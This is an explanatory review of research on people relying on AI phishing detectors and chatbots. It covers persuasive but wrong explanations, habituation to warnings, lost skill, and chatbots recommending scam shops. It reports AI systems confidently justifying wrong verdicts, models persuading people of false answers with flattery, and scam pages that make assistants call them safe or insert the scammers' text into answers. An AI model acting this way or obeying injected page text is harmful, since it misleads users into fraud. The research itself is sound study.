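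Tips about the particular email helped more than generic ones, but errors in them sometimes misled people. *Phishing User Guidance* concludes that wrong advice "can do more harm than good". This is clearly possible for the emails the advice is wrong about, but whether a tool does more harm than good overall depends on how often it makes such errors and how much it helps the rest of the time.

None of this separates the effect of a wrong reason from that of a wrong verdict. An older spam experiment by Stites and colleagues (2021) is more informative. As Morales Flores and colleagues describe it, people relied too much on accurate machine learning models, agreeing with them even when the models were wrong. Adding explanations didn't make people more accurate, and in some cases it seemed to make them agree with more of the models' errors.

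The loan experiment by He and colleagues had a similar result. People who could browse explanations were less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Neither experiment tested a modern chatbot on phishing, but both contradict the common hope that users will read an explanation and notice when its reasoning is wrong.

### Why a bad reason can persuade

A language model can usually give reasons for a wrong verdict. Morales Flores and colleagues published ChatGPT's explanations for the two emails it misjudged before their experiment, and each explanation is flawed in a different way.

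The first email was spam offering remote work. ChatGPT called it legitimate, citing its professional tone, unsubscribe option and lack of urgency or threats, and said it "resembles a typical job advertisement". A scammer can easily write an email with all of these features. The explanation left out the warning signs, including the unrealistic income, vague duties and missing company name. Someone who checked only the points in the explanation might have become more convinced that the email was legitimate.

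The second was the genuine Amazon email, which ChatGPT called phishing. ChatGPT said that Amazon "never" asks customers to reply with card details and that the email used suspicious addresses. Both claims were wrong, since Amazon had sent this email from a legitimate address. A user could have checked the address, but the claim about what Amazon never does would have been much harder to check, and it sounds like standard safety advice.

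Reasons like these shouldn't add much to the user's trust in the verdict. A reason is good evidence only if the AI would have struggled to give it for a wrong verdict. "The link leads to netflix.com" passes this test if software has followed the link, but "The tone is professional" fails because many scams sound professional too. A user without security training may not be able to tell the two kinds of reason apart, and the AI states both with the same confidence.

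Checking also takes effort, and an explanation may make it feel unnecessary. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people handle false answers from AI. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, because one doesn't guarantee another. For instance, the six people who rejected SmishX's wrong verdict doubted it without being able to check it. Other users may doubt an answer and act on it anyway.

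The review finds that explanations alone can make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People tend to rely less on incorrect answers when sources are cited or inconsistencies are noticeable. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. In one experiment they discuss, people who got explanations rated the answers more highly, asked fewer follow-up questions and relied more on the wrong ones.

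This account fits the SmishX results, where most people never opened the detailed report, but it is partly a guess. According to the review, few experiments measure doubt directly. In most, researchers record only the final decision and infer from it what people were thinking.

An AI can also judge a threat correctly but give bad advice about what to do. NYU's *AI advice in the real world* describes an expert review of AI answers to 900 security questions from ordinary users. Recurring faults included outdated or incomplete guidance, inaccurate instructions and too many recommendations for security products. Someone who has just typed their password into a fake site may follow outdated steps for securing their account and believe they are safe.

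### Reasons that nobody reads

An explanation can expose a mistake only if the user reads it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to study trust and found that many participants barely looked at the explanations.

The 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, using data such as grades and tuition debts. For each of 15 students, they made a prediction, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right for 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw only its suggestion. Others also saw which facts had influenced it, shown as coloured highlights in the data, a bar chart or written text.

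Compared with no explanation, a text explanation roughly quadrupled the time people took to make their final choice, while the bar chart tripled it and highlighting almost doubled it. Some of the extra time with text went on reading the paragraph. Even so, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases.

Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The researchers admit that they hid the instruction too well and that it appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed. So the 87% is too high an estimate of how often people ignore explanations in general.

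People seem to ignore the explanations when the AI agrees with their first choice. They took 46% less time over the final choice when it agreed, and they reversed a choice it had agreed with in only 0.68% of cases. This supports the break-even calculation's assumption that the 26 people already fooled by the handmade message stayed fooled. It also suggests a weakness in explanation aids, because users most need to examine the AI's reasons when both they and the AI have judged a scam to be safe, but that is when they are least inclined to do so.

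People who spent longer reading didn't give better answers, either. Those who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds. Hard cases probably take longer, so this doesn't mean that reading does harm. Overall, people went from 65.5% correct on their own to 72.3% with the AI, about as accurate as the AI alone. The explanations hadn't helped them combine their own judgement with the AI's to do better than the AI could by itself.

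### Can people learn which AI to distrust?

Users who can't judge each explanation might still notice over time that an assistant is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. People answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

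The first four conversations established the model's track record, with it arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation tested how much they trusted the model, which could argue for either a true or a false answer. The second experiment was identical except that nobody learned the correct answers, and the third tested both versions.

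| | Persuaded by a model that had always been right | Persuaded by a model that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Didn't learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

People quickly became wary of the bad model if they got feedback, but not otherwise. The model that had been wrong every time even has the higher figure in the second row, though Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive there. After four conversations full of false arguments, people without feedback still had no usable sign that the arguments were false.

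Feedback also had a drawback, because once people trusted a model for having been right, it could mislead them very effectively. In the first experiment, models with a perfect record shifted students' confidence towards false answers by 46 points on the researchers' scale, about the same as their average shift across all answers, true and false.

People tended to rely heavily on the AI from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. This could help explain the SmishX result, since people may have been willing to believe its explanations before it had given them any reason to.

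The conversations were much more persuasive than a hint that only named the answer, so the arguments themselves added to the effect. Models were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer than for a wrong one only if people were already very confident in their own answer. Correct hints had no such advantage. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. People who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying mental effort were the best at resisting persuasion.

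In the fourth experiment, language models persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for other participants. If that carries over to scams, a sceptical friend may struggle to undo a chatbot's reassurance.

This finding may not fully carry over to security warnings. The questions were difficult puzzles, on which people in a preliminary test averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing. In the first two experiments, the last conversation was about the question each person had felt least sure of. The researchers also instructed the models to argue for one side, which an ordinary chatbot wouldn't do unprompted. Most people know more about their own bank than about physics puzzles, so they may be harder to persuade about it.

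But people usually get worse feedback about scams than participants got in any of these experiments. If an AI wrongly clears a phishing message, the user may find out weeks later, when money is missing, and not connect the loss with the chatbot's answer. If it wrongly flags a genuine message, she deletes the message and may never find out. She is most likely to notice the mistakes that harm her, but too late to prevent the harm.

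When users get no feedback, their growing trust in a tool is poor evidence that it deserves trust. In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, participants reported more trust, more self-confidence and a greater need for AI to detect scams in a second questionnaire than in the first. The comparison had no control group, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that a much worse tool might have convinced participants just as well.

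### The cost of ignoring good advice

People can also trust an AI too little. In the main SmishX experiment, 44 of the 125 participants rejected at least one correct verdict after reading the explanation. Of the 90 rejections, 72 involved legitimate messages, and in 15 of the comments explaining them, participants described a general habit of caution. Wang and colleagues consider such caution safe, and it usually is, but someone who ignores a genuine appointment reminder or a fraud alert from their bank can still be harmed.

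In the other 18 cases, people still trusted a phishing message after a correct warning. One participant judged a message offering a discount on energy bills to be low-risk because it didn't ask for personal information. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but the participant had better evidence on the screen, where SmishX showed that the link led to a recently created site unconnected with any official scheme.

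In the small email experiment by Tariq and colleagues, people kept a wrong answer despite correct advice more often than they gave up a correct answer for wrong advice. These counts also depend on how often the assistant was right, so they don't show that people were more inclined to resist correct advice than to follow wrong advice.

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, had students estimate how much of a news article was written by a human and how much by an AI. The students relied more on GPT-4's estimates than on those of other students, and GPT-4's were better. The students' own estimates improved little unless the advice was good and they relied on it.

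An AI's mistakes can also make users distrust it later. In the role-playing part of *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, false alarms reduced clicks on links just as correct warnings did. The researchers saw no direct harm in this, but cautioned that people who keep seeing false alarms are more likely to ignore similar warnings. Users may therefore follow an AI's mistaken warnings at first and later ignore its correct ones.

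Telling people to trust AI less is too crude a solution, because it would reduce the benefit they get when the AI is right as well as the harm when it is wrong. Suppose a publicity campaign halved the AI's influence on people in both cases. In the break-even calculation, g would fall from 0.14 to 0.07 and l from 0.36 to 0.18, so the break-even point would still be 28%. But an AI that missed 10% of threats would help people recognise 4.5 more phishing messages in every 100, instead of nine.

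To do better, people have to doubt the AI more when it is wrong than when it is right, and one clue is the verdict itself. They have more reason to question a "safe" verdict than a "dangerous" one, even when the "safe" verdict comes with the better explanation. Scammers work hard to make their messages look safe and have little reason to make them look more dangerous, so a mistaken "safe" may be what the scammer intended. A user who acts on it can lose her savings. Acting on a mistaken "dangerous" often leads to nothing worse than a call to the bank, as long as she calls instead of just deleting the message.

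## Does an assistant on duty make people less watchful?

When software checks every message, users have less reason to check for themselves. They may stop reading warnings because they have seen so many, stop expecting threats because so few reach them, or assume that a message without a warning is safe. There is good evidence that people tune out ordinary security warnings, but the evidence is mixed on whether they miss more phishing when it is rare. Researchers have hardly tested whether people take a missing warning as a sign of safety. Almost none of these studies used AI explanations, so conclusions about how those explanations affect attention are mostly inference.

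### The second showing

People start to habituate to security warnings almost at once. *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, quotes a brain-imaging study that found a "dramatic drop" in activity in the brain's visual processing centres after only the second exposure to a warning. The usual explanation is that the brain forms a model of the warning at first sight and compares later warnings with it. If they match, the person unconsciously relies on the model and looks less closely. Korka and colleagues note that people who get used to ignoring a warning in one place may also ignore a similar one elsewhere, as some Internet Explorer users did in the browser experiment.

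In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed the process over a working week. Fifteen people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Every day they saw 40 security warnings, four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the others appeared in four versions: with a symbol, on a red background, jiggling or zooming in.

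Attention fell within each day and over the week. People's eyes paused an average of 9.1 times per image on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. The published estimates imply that the number of pauses fell by about 0.76 over a warning's four showings in a day, then rose by about 0.37, roughly half the drop, by the next day. Attention fell more slowly for warnings whose appearance changed.

But people don't see 160 warnings in half an hour at home, and they can glance at a warning and still obey it. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on people's own phones. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit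 card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on these rules. They saw about five warnings a day, about a third of which included a forbidden request.

| Warning's appearance | Participants | Forbidden apps rejected at the start | Rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 55 | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 47 | 87% | 76% |

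The students still seemed to care at the end, when they rated their concern about the forbidden requests at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. Both groups could have learned that nothing bad happened when they broke the rules, so this doesn't explain why people kept heeding the changing warnings more often.

A break of a day or more seemed to help here too, multiplying the odds that a student would heed the next risky warning by about 2.2 (from the published coefficient of 0.787). The evidence for this is weaker because the result is significant only on a one-sided test.

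### A new text in the same window

*APOLLO* argues that explanations already work like warnings that change, because the text differs from one email to the next. If so, a language model would reduce habituation with no extra effort. But the changes that Vance and colleagues tested were visual, such as a red background or a jiggle, which people can notice before they read a word. People have to be reading the warning already for new text in a familiar window to help them.

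The phone experiment suggests that new text may not be enough. In the group whose warnings always looked the same, the list of permissions still changed from app to app, but these students ended up installing almost half of the forbidden apps. Vance and colleagues also describe a 2013 online experiment in which people saw a dialog box repeatedly in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

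An AI explanation may hold attention better than a list of permissions, because it tells the reader something specific about her own email. If she sees phishing warnings less often than five times a day, her attention also has longer to recover. The experiments on AI-written warnings (Cau and colleagues, *APOLLO*, and *Explain, Don’t Just Warn!*) gave people only a few warnings in a single session, so they can't show whether explanations hold attention over time. The company study by Lain and colleagues lasted 15 months, but its banners were not AI explanations.

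In the closest evidence, Cau and colleagues found an indirect link between a warning's familiarity and clicking through it. A proper test would run for weeks. One group would see new explanations in an unchanging window, another would see the same text every time, and a third would see new explanations in a window whose appearance also changed.

### Fewer threats, more misses

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested this with simulated office work in which each participant handled 300 emails. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of a participant's emails (three, 15 or 60). They were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate.

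Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate. A drop in the rate from 20% to 5% would reduce accuracy about as much as a drop from 5% to 1.25%, because both divide the rate by four. Accuracy would therefore keep falling as attacks became very rare.

People can become less watchful even if they are as good as ever at telling phishing from harmless mail. Suppose a user catches 80% of phishing emails and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. After months of seeing almost no phishing, she becomes more trusting, and now catches 52% and wrongly flags 5%. Her sensitivity, d', is about 1.7 in both cases. If she receives 10,000 emails, 100 of them phishing, she now misses 48 phishing emails instead of 20, but her false alarms fall from 1,980 to 495. Becoming more trusting is an understandable response to a safe inbox, because she makes far fewer mistakes overall. However, one of the extra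 misses could do her much more harm than all the false alarms.

The evidence that rarity has this effect on phishing detection is mixed. According to *Phishing psychology* (2019), a blog post by the security company Kaspersky, Sawyer and Hancock tested only 33 students. If the groups were equally large, the 1% group faced about 33 attacks in total, too few to measure the size of the effect well.

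Wei (2023), in a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the finding with real emails, and more of them. Misses, sensitivity and bias did not differ significantly between phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, concluded that a low rate of phishing can influence how people classify emails. But their participants detected phishing at close to chance throughout, so there was little room for their performance to drop when phishing was rare.

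The first two studies may have found different results because they gave participants different tasks. Wei asked participants to identify phishing, while Sawyer and Hancock gave theirs office work. People who are looking for phishing may stay alert even when they find very little. If so, the office task is the better guide to everyday email, since few people open their inbox to look for threats.

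The evidence from other fields is clearer. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, people missed 13% of targets when targets were common and 29% when they made up half the cases. So people may already miss more targets when half the items are targets than when most are.

Half the messages were phishing in several experiments on AI help, including the main SmishX experiment and the chatbot study by Tariq and colleagues. Participants who find threats that often have good reason to keep looking. On an ordinary day, when phishing is rare and they have other things to do, they would probably catch a smaller share of it. Wei's result is only partly reassuring on this point, since the highest phishing rate in that study was 20%.

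Sawyer and Hancock call the wider problem a "prevalence paradox", in which the more attacks the software stops, the more likely people are to miss the rest. They also consider whether an attacker could exploit this by deliberately keeping attacks rare. A better filter can still make people safer, even if they miss a larger share of the attacks that get through. Suppose a filter cuts the phishing someone receives from 20 emails in every 100 to one, and the share she misses doubles from 20% to 40%. She now misses 0.4 phishing emails in every 100 messages, down from four.

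An AI that explains its warnings could have the same side effect when users read messages it doesn't flag. When it does flag one, the user learns that this message is much more likely than usual to be a threat, which should counteract the effect of rarity. Sawyer and Hancock's experiment doesn't test either prediction.

### How reliable a detector seems

Rare threats also make an accurate AI look unreliable. Suppose an AI is right about 98% of phishing emails and 98% of harmless ones, and it checks the same 10,000 emails, 100 of them phishing:

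| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 98 | 2 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 |

Two thirds of the AI's warnings are false alarms, so a user who has read that it is "98% accurate" will expect far more reliable warnings than someone who has used it for a year. People can learn how reliable a system is from a description or from using it, and the two may lead them to different decisions. Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) examine this difference for phishing detection in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*.

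*Phishing for Billions*, an article on the security research site SoS-VO, describes a study of why people rely on anti-phishing tools. People became strongly sceptical of tools that repeatedly flagged messages by mistake. They trusted a very accurate tool more if it alerted them regularly, because each correct alert was more evidence that it worked.

Those regular alerts also cause habituation through repetition. A user could come to trust a tool more while reading its warnings less, which would make her less likely to notice a mistaken one.

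*Phishing for Billions*, a University of Arkansas summary of the same study, reports that a lack of transparency about how a tool works was also an important source of distrust. Explanations might therefore raise trust, as they may have for SmishX users, whether or not the tool deserves it.

Trust is useful when it matches how reliable the tool is, which researchers call calibrated trust. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* summarises the 2021 website experiment with 865 people, in which trust was better calibrated when the detector was more accurate and worse calibrated when the consequences of a mistake were more serious. The time the detector took made no significant difference. The result for serious consequences is worrying because that is when people most need a realistic view of the tool.

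In another experiment that the review summarises, the accuracy of the warnings mattered more than any other feature tested. More accurate warnings helped people catch more threats, raise fewer false alarms and feel less anxious, and people followed them more often. These results come from varying how often a detector is right, so they don't show whether a written explanation would make people better or worse at judging when to trust it.

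### When no warning appears

A user whose assistant checks every message may take the lack of a warning as a sign that a message is safe. In the example above, one in 100 emails was phishing before the check, but only two of the 9,704 unflagged emails are, or about one in 4,900. She is right to worry less about an unflagged email, but she has no warning to make her look twice at the two phishing emails that remain.

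This problem mainly concerns assistants that run all the time. A person who asks a chatbot about a message gets an answer, and an explicit "safe" can be very persuasive, as when SmishX wrongly cleared the cryptocurrency message. The absence of a warning from an assistant that is always running is a weaker signal, and people may not consciously notice it.

The closest evidence from email concerns notices that an email has been scanned. In *Falling for Phishing* (2021), such a notice made people feel safe, and *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* (2024) reports the same sense of security. Because a scan notice shows readers that a particular email has been checked, it is plausible that they would also trust an unmarked email if they knew every email had been checked, but these findings don't establish that.

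Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same inbox. The first group would see AI warnings on only some of the phishing emails, while the second would see no warnings. If the first group missed more of the phishing emails that were unmarked for both groups, the warnings on the other emails would be the cause. The experiment by Cau and colleagues couldn't detect this effect because both of its phishing emails carried warnings. In the PhishXplain study, people judged phishing sites without warnings only after the warnings had stopped for everyone, so nobody had reason to think that an unmarked site had passed a check.

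People can also misread the absence of a warning because they don't know which checks their software makes. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* tested 35 popular email services in 2017 by sending them messages with forged sender addresses. Under the right conditions, forged messages reached the inbox at 33 of them, but only nine ever marked an unverified sender. At 25 services, a forged message that seemed to come from someone the recipient knew, or from another user of the same service, could appear with that person's photo, contact details or past emails, although the service couldn't verify the message.

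Only four services showed their warnings consistently in their mobile apps. Someone who had learned to look for the warning on her computer could open the same forged email on her phone and see no warning.

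## Do people get worse at spotting deception without the AI?

An assistant that checks people's email can't help them when they get a phone call or log in on a borrowed computer. After relying on it for months, they might handle these situations worse than if they had never had it. The main evidence for this is a four-week study of fake news in which people's unaided judgement declined, but the study can't show that the AI caused the decline. No published study seems to have taken a phishing aid away from people after weeks of use. There is also evidence that AI can teach people to recognise phishing, though nobody knows how long the benefit lasts.

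### Twelve conversations in a month

At the MIT Media Lab, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. There were three sessions, two weeks apart, each with three parts:

1. People judged four items on their own, two real and two fake.
2. They discussed the same four items with a chatbot, in up to nine exchanges per item, and judged them again.
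3. They judged four new items without the chatbot.

The chatbot used GPT-4o, could search the web, and had instructions to persuade people of the correct answer. The researchers had already removed six items that it misjudged, leaving 49 that it got right. People changed their minds in 81% of the conversations that they began with a wrong answer.

With the chatbot, people's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points (22 in the first session, 15 in the second and 26 in the third). But on the new items they judged alone afterwards, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session (p < .001). Almost all of the drop was on fake items. Accuracy on real news barely changed, whereas it would have risen if people had simply become more trusting.

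The decline is measured from the test at the end of the first session, when people had already used the chatbot, and not from before the study started, as MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* says. The test at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill. On that test, people scored 3.4 points higher in week two than at the beginning of the study, and 6.8 points lower in week four. Neither difference was statistically significant.

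The clear decline appeared only when people had just used the chatbot. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness may partly explain it.

### How far can we blame the AI?

The study had no group that judged the same items without a chatbot, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. People were paid for each 40-minute session and may just have been bored by the end of the third, so a group without AI might have declined as much. Trattner (2026) makes the same objection in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, and adds that a change between two sets of items can't measure lost skill unless the sets are equally hard.

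Rani and colleagues distributed the 49 items across the three sessions but don't report matching them for difficulty. An even split would give each session about 16 items, and the final test might then have drawn on only eight, four of them fake. One very convincing picture among those four could lower accuracy on fakes by up to 25 percentage points. The analysis adjusted for differences between people but not between items, so the low p-value doesn't rule out an effect of item difficulty.

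Twelve conversations in a month also seem unlikely to undo a skill that people developed over years of reading the news. They could more easily make someone less attentive for the next ten minutes.

About a quarter of the participants (18 of 67) came to feel that the chatbot was teaching them. One complained in the first session that it didn't cite sources, but by week four credited it with teaching the habit of comparing several. The researchers contrast this group's confidence with its declining performance, but they report the decline only for all 67 participants together. They also classed 14 people as increasingly dependent on the AI and eight as increasingly sceptical of it. These two categories are loose, since the researchers use the same person's remark about being "fairly passive" to illustrate both.

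Experiments on other tasks give better evidence that AI can cause at least a temporary decline. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks including maths and reading. People who had used AI did worse when they had to work alone, and gave up more often. The researchers suggest that AI gets people used to immediate answers. But people used the AI only briefly and were tested straight afterwards, so these trials don't show a lasting loss of skill either.

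MIT News also compares the fake news result with a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, there were only 19 doctors, and the number of adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly.

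### Is it better for the AI to ask questions?

Danry told MIT News that AIs that "tell" people the answer are more likely to make them reliant, while those that "ask" are better at helping them learn. That is plausible, but the study didn't compare the two kinds of chatbot. Everyone used the same chatbot, and the researchers had a language model label what it did in each conversation. They then checked whether those behaviors correlated with participants' accuracy on fake items, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

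Guiding questions, such as "What details can you verify?", had a slight negative correlation with accuracy during the conversation (−0.18) and a positive correlation with accuracy afterwards (0.29, p = .047). But their correlation with accuracy *before* the conversation was stronger, at 0.46. Rani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that questioning helped people learn over the four weeks. It could equally mean that the chatbot asked more guiding questions of people who were already good at the task.

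The researchers examined about twenty strategies, so they would expect roughly one result with a p-value below .05 by chance alone. Not every kind of question went with better results, either. When the chatbot asked people how confident they were, they tended to do worse on their own afterwards (−0.42).

Two larger experiments compared different kinds of help. In *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026), 961 people checked factual claims. One AI tool guided users through the evidence without giving a verdict, while another gave a verdict with supporting evidence. Both improved accuracy considerably at first. Ten days later, the researchers tested people on new claims without the tools. Neither AI group did detectably better than people who had only read unrelated news.

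People who had searched for evidence themselves did much better than the other three groups, which suggests that they learned from doing the work. But the researchers added this group in a later phase instead of randomly assigning people to all four groups at once, so other differences between the groups may explain the result. The comparison with unrelated news is more reliable, and it suggests that the AI failed to teach people, not that it made them worse.

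Trattner describes a similar experiment with 552 adults, who practised on ten health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, while others had to look at the evidence and judge each claim before seeing the AI's answer. About eight days later, 474 of them returned to judge 16 new claims without the AI. Those who had judged first did no better, and may have done slightly worse (p = .052).

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) concludes from earlier work that assistants can prevent a loss in later performance by asking questions or holding back answers, but that researchers hadn't yet shown that such assistants leave people better off than having no AI at all.

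### Phishing lessons written by a language model

A language model can also teach people about phishing before they encounter it. *Improving Phishing Resilience with AI-Generated Training* (Greco, Desolda and colleagues, University of Bari, 2025) tested lessons written by OpenAI's o3-mini on 480 people. Each lesson introduced the problem, then showed a phishing email with suspicious parts people could click to see what was wrong. It then explained how to check senders and links, and gave people two or three emails to classify, with immediate feedback.

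Before the lesson, each person judged twelve emails, half of them phishing. Afterwards they judged twelve different ones. The researchers drew both sets at random from the same 36 emails and balanced them for topic and difficulty, so harder emails are much less likely to explain changes here than in the MIT study.

The first experiment, with 80 people, compared four ways of instructing the model to tailor a lesson to someone's personality. People improved overall, and no method was clearly better than the others. The second, with 400 people, compared tailored lessons with generic ones and short lessons with long ones:

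| Lesson | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, 9 minutes | 69.6% | 79.8% | 10.2 |
| Tailored, 9 minutes | 70.9% | 77.5% | 6.6 |
| Generic, 18 minutes | 73.2% | 83.8% | 10.6 |
| Tailored, 18 minutes | 72.8% | 78.1% | 5.3 |

Averaged over the four groups, people caught 74% of the phishing emails before the lesson and 86% afterwards. The published scores imply that the share of legitimate emails they wrongly flagged also fell slightly, from 31% to 27%. That would raise d', a measure of how well people tell the two kinds of email apart, from about 1.15 to 1.71, so they didn't just become more suspicious.

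Tailoring the lessons didn't help, and making them longer doesn't seem to have helped either. Scores rose by about eight points on average with both the 9-minute and 18-minute versions. The researchers recommend longer lessons because people given the 18-minute version were slightly more accurate (p = .048), but that comparison combines scores from before and after the lesson, and those people were already ahead at the start.

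Like the MIT study, the Bari experiments had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from practice, although people didn't see the same emails twice. The researchers also tested everyone in the same session as the lesson, so we can't tell whether the gains lasted even until the next day.

Other findings on how long training works are mixed. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists an experiment with 892 people in which an institution's training had no effect over 10 days but improved results over 63 days. It also lists a training video, just under three minutes on average, that made no difference. *Use of Phishing Training to Improve Security Warning Compliance*, a field experiment by Yang, Xiong and colleagues, found that knowledge alone wasn't enough to protect people.

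Training can even backfire. In the 15-month company study, Lain and colleagues sent half the employees to a training page if they fell for a fake phishing email. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the half without training. Some of these clicks came before people had seen the page, but 801 people in that half clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other. The training didn't help, and the researchers warn that it may have made people more vulnerable.

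People can also learn a rule and apply it too widely. In *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?*, which tested lessons from a voice assistant, participants were too suspicious of legitimate emails. One rejected a genuine message from a mayor's office because scammers often pose as authorities.

### Why a lesson might teach more than a verdict

If an AI tells someone that a text message isn't from Netflix, its verdict protects her from that message but may not help her judge the next one, which claims to come from her bank. A lesson gives her a rule, such as checking where a link leads, and makes her practise it. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) similarly argues, about health claims, that people can apply a rule about evidence to a new topic because the rule doesn't depend on the topic.

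The verdict also removes a chance to practise, because she no longer needs to look at the link herself. Without the AI, she might have looked, and after enough messages she would probably do so out of habit. But if she never looked at links anyway, she has no such habit to lose, and the AI would do little harm to her skill. This may be why people who had used Althea did no worse than those who had read unrelated news.

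An explanation such as "The link doesn't lead to Netflix's website" contains a useful rule, but readers have to notice that it applies to other messages too. SmishX's users read explanations like this and showed no sign of improving, while people in the PhishXplain study, who had to write down their reasons, did better on new websites.

*Embedding Training Within Warnings Improves Skills of Identifying Phishing Webpages* (2019) comes closest to testing what happens when a phishing aid is removed. It compared Chrome's ordinary warning with two versions that also taught people how to recognise phishing. People first dealt with ten login pages with the warnings on, then judged ten others without them, and did so again a week later.

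All three versions worked about equally well while the warnings were present. Once the warnings were gone, people who had seen the teaching versions did better, immediately and after a week, which shows that a warning can leave people with some skill. A test that ended while the warnings were still on would have missed this difference. But people used the warnings for only one session, so the study doesn't show what happens after months of relying on them. It also predates explanations written by language models.

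### From fake news to phishing

The participants in the MIT and Althea studies judged news and factual claims, not security warnings. Recognising phishing may be easier to learn, because a person who learns to find the real domain in a web address can use that skill on almost any suspicious link. Much of what people need to judge a news story applies only to that story. In one conversation from the MIT study, about a fake picture of the World Economic Forum in Davos, the chatbot explained who founded the forum and what it does, which doesn't help people judge the next picture.

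The MIT participants had to discuss every item with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, whereas an email assistant might show a short warning a few times a month. People would therefore have fewer chances to become dependent on the assistant or to learn from it.

Other parts of the result could apply more easily to email. If people pay less attention just after an AI has checked something for them, they might be careless with the next email as well as the next headline. They are also unlikely to notice their own skill declining, because phishing is rare and they seldom find out which messages they misjudged.

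To measure a lasting effect, researchers would have to give one group AI explanations for several months, give another group none, and then test both on the same emails without the explanations. A second test a few weeks later would show whether any difference was a loss of skill or just a habit of waiting for the AI.

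## Can the assistant itself lead people into a scam?

An assistant can lead a user to a new threat, as well as miss one that has already reached them, such as a phishing email. When someone asks a chatbot where to buy a coat or log in to their bank, it sometimes recommends a fake website. Scammers can also build web pages that an assistant will call safe, or that insert the scammers' own text into its answer. Security companies demonstrated all of this in 2026, but most of them sell protection against the dangers they report, and their tests don't show how many people have lost money.

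### Asking where to shop

*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September 2026 test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity by Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits. Podqi asked the chatbots about some 151 brands, from small labels to Lululemon and Birkenstock. Its questions included which websites were best for buying a brand and whether it shipped abroad. Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%.

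Podqi collected 6,795 answers in all, and about 9% contained a risky site, according to Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. Very few of those answers warned the shopper:

| What the answer did with the risky site | Share of risky answers | Per 1,000 answers of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended it as a place to shop | 57% | 51 |
| Showed it without comment | 34% | 31 |
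| Warned against it | 9% | 8 |

About one answer in 20 recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned people most often, in 24% of its risky answers. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, the other two must have warned people in only about 3% of theirs.

Podqi defines "risky" broadly, to include shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses. It has a commercial reason to count all three. But an abandoned address can't be used to steal from anyone until a scammer takes it over, and buying a fake handbag is a different problem from having a card number stolen. The share of answers that could have led someone to a phishing site must therefore be lower than 9%.

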